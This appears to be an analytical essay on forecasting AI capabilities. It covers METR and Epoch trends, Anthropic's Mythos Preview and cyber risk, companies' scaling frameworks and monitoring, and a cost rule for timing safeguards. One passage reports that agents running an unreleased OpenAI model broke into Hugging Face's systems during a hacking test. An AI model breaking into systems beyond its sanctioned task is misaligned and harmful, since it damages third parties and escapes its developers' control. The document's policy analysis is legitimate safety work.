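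METR's set of tasks is close to the limit of what it can measure. In February 2026 it had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR has warned since May that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move the estimate by hours. METR also often had to guess how long these tasks take people.

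The slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 129-day doubling time, such an error would shift the date for reaching any given horizon by about five months. The scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol matters more, because its lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about 19 months of progress at the same rate.

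Results also depend on which measure's trend a forecaster extends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setting. The speedup would not have shown up at all in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured.

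Loss has its own problems as a trend. OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that a change in tokenization affected the earliest scores. Different companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows how long the new line can continue, because the floor on loss is unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But when OpenAI released the data, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

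Task length shows a similar gap between the trend line and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for real work inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times longer. It also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Four months is a short period, and the extrapolated figures were converted into hours from another capability index. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly two years at 129 days per doubling, so a forecaster who applied METR's line directly to office work would predict long task horizons too early.

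Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests in November with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nevertheless graded "borderline above the bar" on those design tasks, up from clearly below it for models a year earlier, but two grades a year apart are too few for a trend line.

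## Cyber capabilities in 2026 and what preparedness needs from a forecast

In February 2026, the seven-month trend line for AI task length was about eleven months behind the best model. Whether an error of that size matters depends on how long safeguards take to put in place. Cybersecurity was an early test, because software maintainers suddenly had only months to prepare for models that could attack their software.

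### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers got similar tools.

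Two months later Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting a known one as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and extended the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecast based on the trend would have put a model this good in about November 2026, a signed error of plus seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Sceptics who had called the two models equal were often relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

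Seven months is far too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz doesn't see a break in the trend after accounting for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models, but he thinks the renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break.

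The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded severe flaws was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Much of that increase may reflect spending, because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of the model. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

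If that is right, defenders could have found many of these flaws before April but lacked a reason to pay for the search. There had been signs of rapid progress. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and forecasters had already underestimated the 2025 score on the hacking benchmark Cybench by 20 points.

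### What it cost to be late

Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. Restricting the model gave defenders some time. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If a forecast had put the capability in April instead of November, and defenders had believed it, they could have had about nine months to prepare instead of two.

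OpenAI's late preparation led to delays. In the summer of 2026, agents running one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest danger level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August and that the company also delayed parts of Astra's release.

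A better forecast might not have prevented the break-in. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped it, but the company had not applied them during the research where the break-in occurred.

The attacks that reached the public that autumn were less sophisticated. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

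Defenders could have prepared for these attacks by foreseeing that familiar kinds would become easy to carry out, and by installing protections that already existed. The agency's account covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it may miss the most skilled ones. Still, it gives no reason to blame the autumn's damage on the seven-month error about Mythos Preview. The problems that can be traced to late preparation are mostly OpenAI's delays and the rush to repair software.

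### How companies decide that a safeguard is due

Since Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Each policy sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The companies differ in what they accept as evidence that a model has reached a threshold.

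OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mainly bases its safeguards on observed capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. But OpenAI has also acted on weaker evidence. Scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company then began planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so extending the trend gave it about two months' notice.

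OpenAI introduced stricter controls for Astra once it could not rule out the Critical level, as described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have delayed the controls by 25 days. Anthropic took a similar approach in February. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but published a report on sabotage risk anyway because it found that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026).

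Anthropic has also used effective compute. Its earlier policy called for a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after a fixed number of months of other improvements. The first version also wanted a sixfold buffer, so that a warning test would be failed well before the model became dangerous. How much time this buys depends on a forecast:

months of warning = 12 × log(buffer) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

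A sixfold compute buffer lasts about 25 months at the growth of 2.4 times a year that Cotra assumed in 2020, and nine months at the measured 10.7 times a year. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise number. It had also admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. It had considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but a compute buffer gives little protection against a skill that appears abruptly.

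Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for risk reports every three to six months, with extra ones for significantly more capable models. Its threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast, because Anthropic counts the threshold as reached if it sees AI progress double in speed, or expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the alert thresholds on its warning tests low enough to flag a dangerous level that a model might reach before the next full assessment. Google may lower the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. But it also says it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level, which would leave little time for any that are slow to build.

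| What triggers action | Example | What someone must see first |
|---|---|---|
| Observed capability | OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | The capability itself |
| Capability not ruled out | OpenAI's controls on Astra | Test results close to the threshold |
| Forecast | OpenAI's planning for High; Google's alert thresholds | A rising measurement |
| Effective compute | Anthropic's earlier testing interval | A larger training run |

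None of these triggers applies the usual visible-path requirement, which is that someone explain how a model will acquire a capability. The trigger in the first row is stricter, because it applies only once the capability exists. That can work for a company's own releases, since the company can hold a model back until the safeguards are ready. It doesn't protect the public if a competitor releases first, or if the model causes harm during testing.

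The frameworks require a visible path from a capability to a disaster. Google sets its critical levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so a danger that nobody has described gets no threshold. The frameworks can also leave out dangers that people have described. In February 2026, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, reported that every member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, none for cyberattacks. The company restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, and another company might have judged differently.

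OpenAI has started to move away from capability thresholds as the only trigger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would revise its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under that rule, the run itself would trigger this work, regardless of the model's expected capabilities.

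### The date to be ready by

A simple rule shows which part of a forecast matters for preparation. Suppose that each month without a safeguard after the capability arrives costs L, and each month with a safeguard that nobody needs yet costs C. Now consider putting off readiness by one month. If the capability hasn't arrived, the delay saves C. If it has, the delay costs L. With p as the chance that it has arrived, waiting is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × C is greater than p × L. The two sides are equal when:

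p = C ÷ (C + L)

The best date to be ready is therefore when the cumulative chance of arrival reaches that value. If L is nine times C, the value is 1 ÷ 10, so the safeguard should be ready by the date when that chance reaches 10 percent. Rabi used the same reasoning when he told Fermi that 10 percent isn't remote if people may die.

The early tail of a forecast can be far from its median. In Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, the two were 21 years apart, at 2031 and 2052. Someone who accepted that forecast and thought being unprepared was nine times as bad as preparing too early should have aimed to be ready by 2031. Aiming for 2052 makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

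In this invented example, a capability will arrive within a 20-month window, with every moment equally likely, and L is nine times C. The costs below are averages over the possible arrival dates, in multiples of C.

| When the safeguard is ready | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Month 2, the true 10% date | 9 |
| Month 10, the median | 25 |
| Month 9, the 10% date in a forecast seven months too late | 21 |
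| Five months before the window, the 10% date in a forecast seven months too early | 15 |

A forecast that is seven months too late more than doubles the cost, while one that is seven months too early raises it by two thirds. It is therefore better to err slightly early than equally late. The rule gives the date for being ready, so work has to start earlier by the full lead time. If repairing old software takes three years and the 10 percent date is two years away, work that starts now is already a year late.

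The visible-path requirement is most harmful here because it removes probability from the early tail. At 5 percent a year, the unlisted routes in the earlier invented example reach a cumulative 10 percent on their own in just over two years. A strict visible-path forecaster with no listed route would never reach 10 percent, so it would never schedule the safeguard. However, the date is very sensitive to the assumed rate. Reaching 10 percent takes ten and a half years at 1 percent a year, and one year at 10 percent.

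The rule also depends on who bears the losses. Slower research hurts the company itself, but much of the damage from an attack falls on its customers and strangers. If the company would suffer only a ninth of that damage, then L equals C from its point of view, and it would aim for the median date even with a perfect forecast. Competition adds to the incentive to delay. Anthropic explains that it no longer promises to meet its strictest safety recommendations alone, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies could end up setting the pace.

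The constant monthly costs are a simplification. A catastrophe might do all its damage in the first week, which is a reason to be ready earlier. But a safeguard built early might protect against the wrong thing, which makes early preparation less valuable.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for a group of about thirty governments, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on little evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary. Waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities leap forward. These two risks correspond to C and L. The report suggests that frameworks like the companies' might ease the dilemma by tying safeguards to new evidence of risk, or by making developers show that a model is safe before they release it.

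foxphilip observes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition cited real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. Governments that wanted proof of the risk before acting got it in about a year, but only after attacks had occurred.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting numbers on such risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so their probabilities are guesses that look like measurements. This is a serious problem for the readiness rule, as the range from one year to ten and a half shows, but less so for hacking, where Epoch AI had a measured trend to extend. A government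 that refuses to name a probability must still decide whether to prepare. If it thinks being unready is nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, and still postpones a safeguard, it is acting as though the chance were below 10 percent.

The objection to restricting AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands concentrate power and create single points of failure. If the feared capability never comes, the industry will still be concentrated. The readiness rule handles this badly because it treats C as a monthly expense that ends when the safeguard is removed, and a licensing system that protects incumbents may be very hard to remove.

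Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Repairing old flaws, for example, also stops human attackers. Its C is close to zero, so under the rule it is worth doing now, whether or not there is a visible path to better hacking models. The British agency's judgement that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw also supports their view. But if securing the world's software takes years, as Anthropic thinks it might, a policy of resilience depends on early warning at least as much as a policy of restriction does.

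Project Glasswing paid for repairs that would be useful anyway, but it also gave some of the world's largest technology companies first access to the best tool for the job. Anthropic set aside $4 million in donations for open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for using its own model. In October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.
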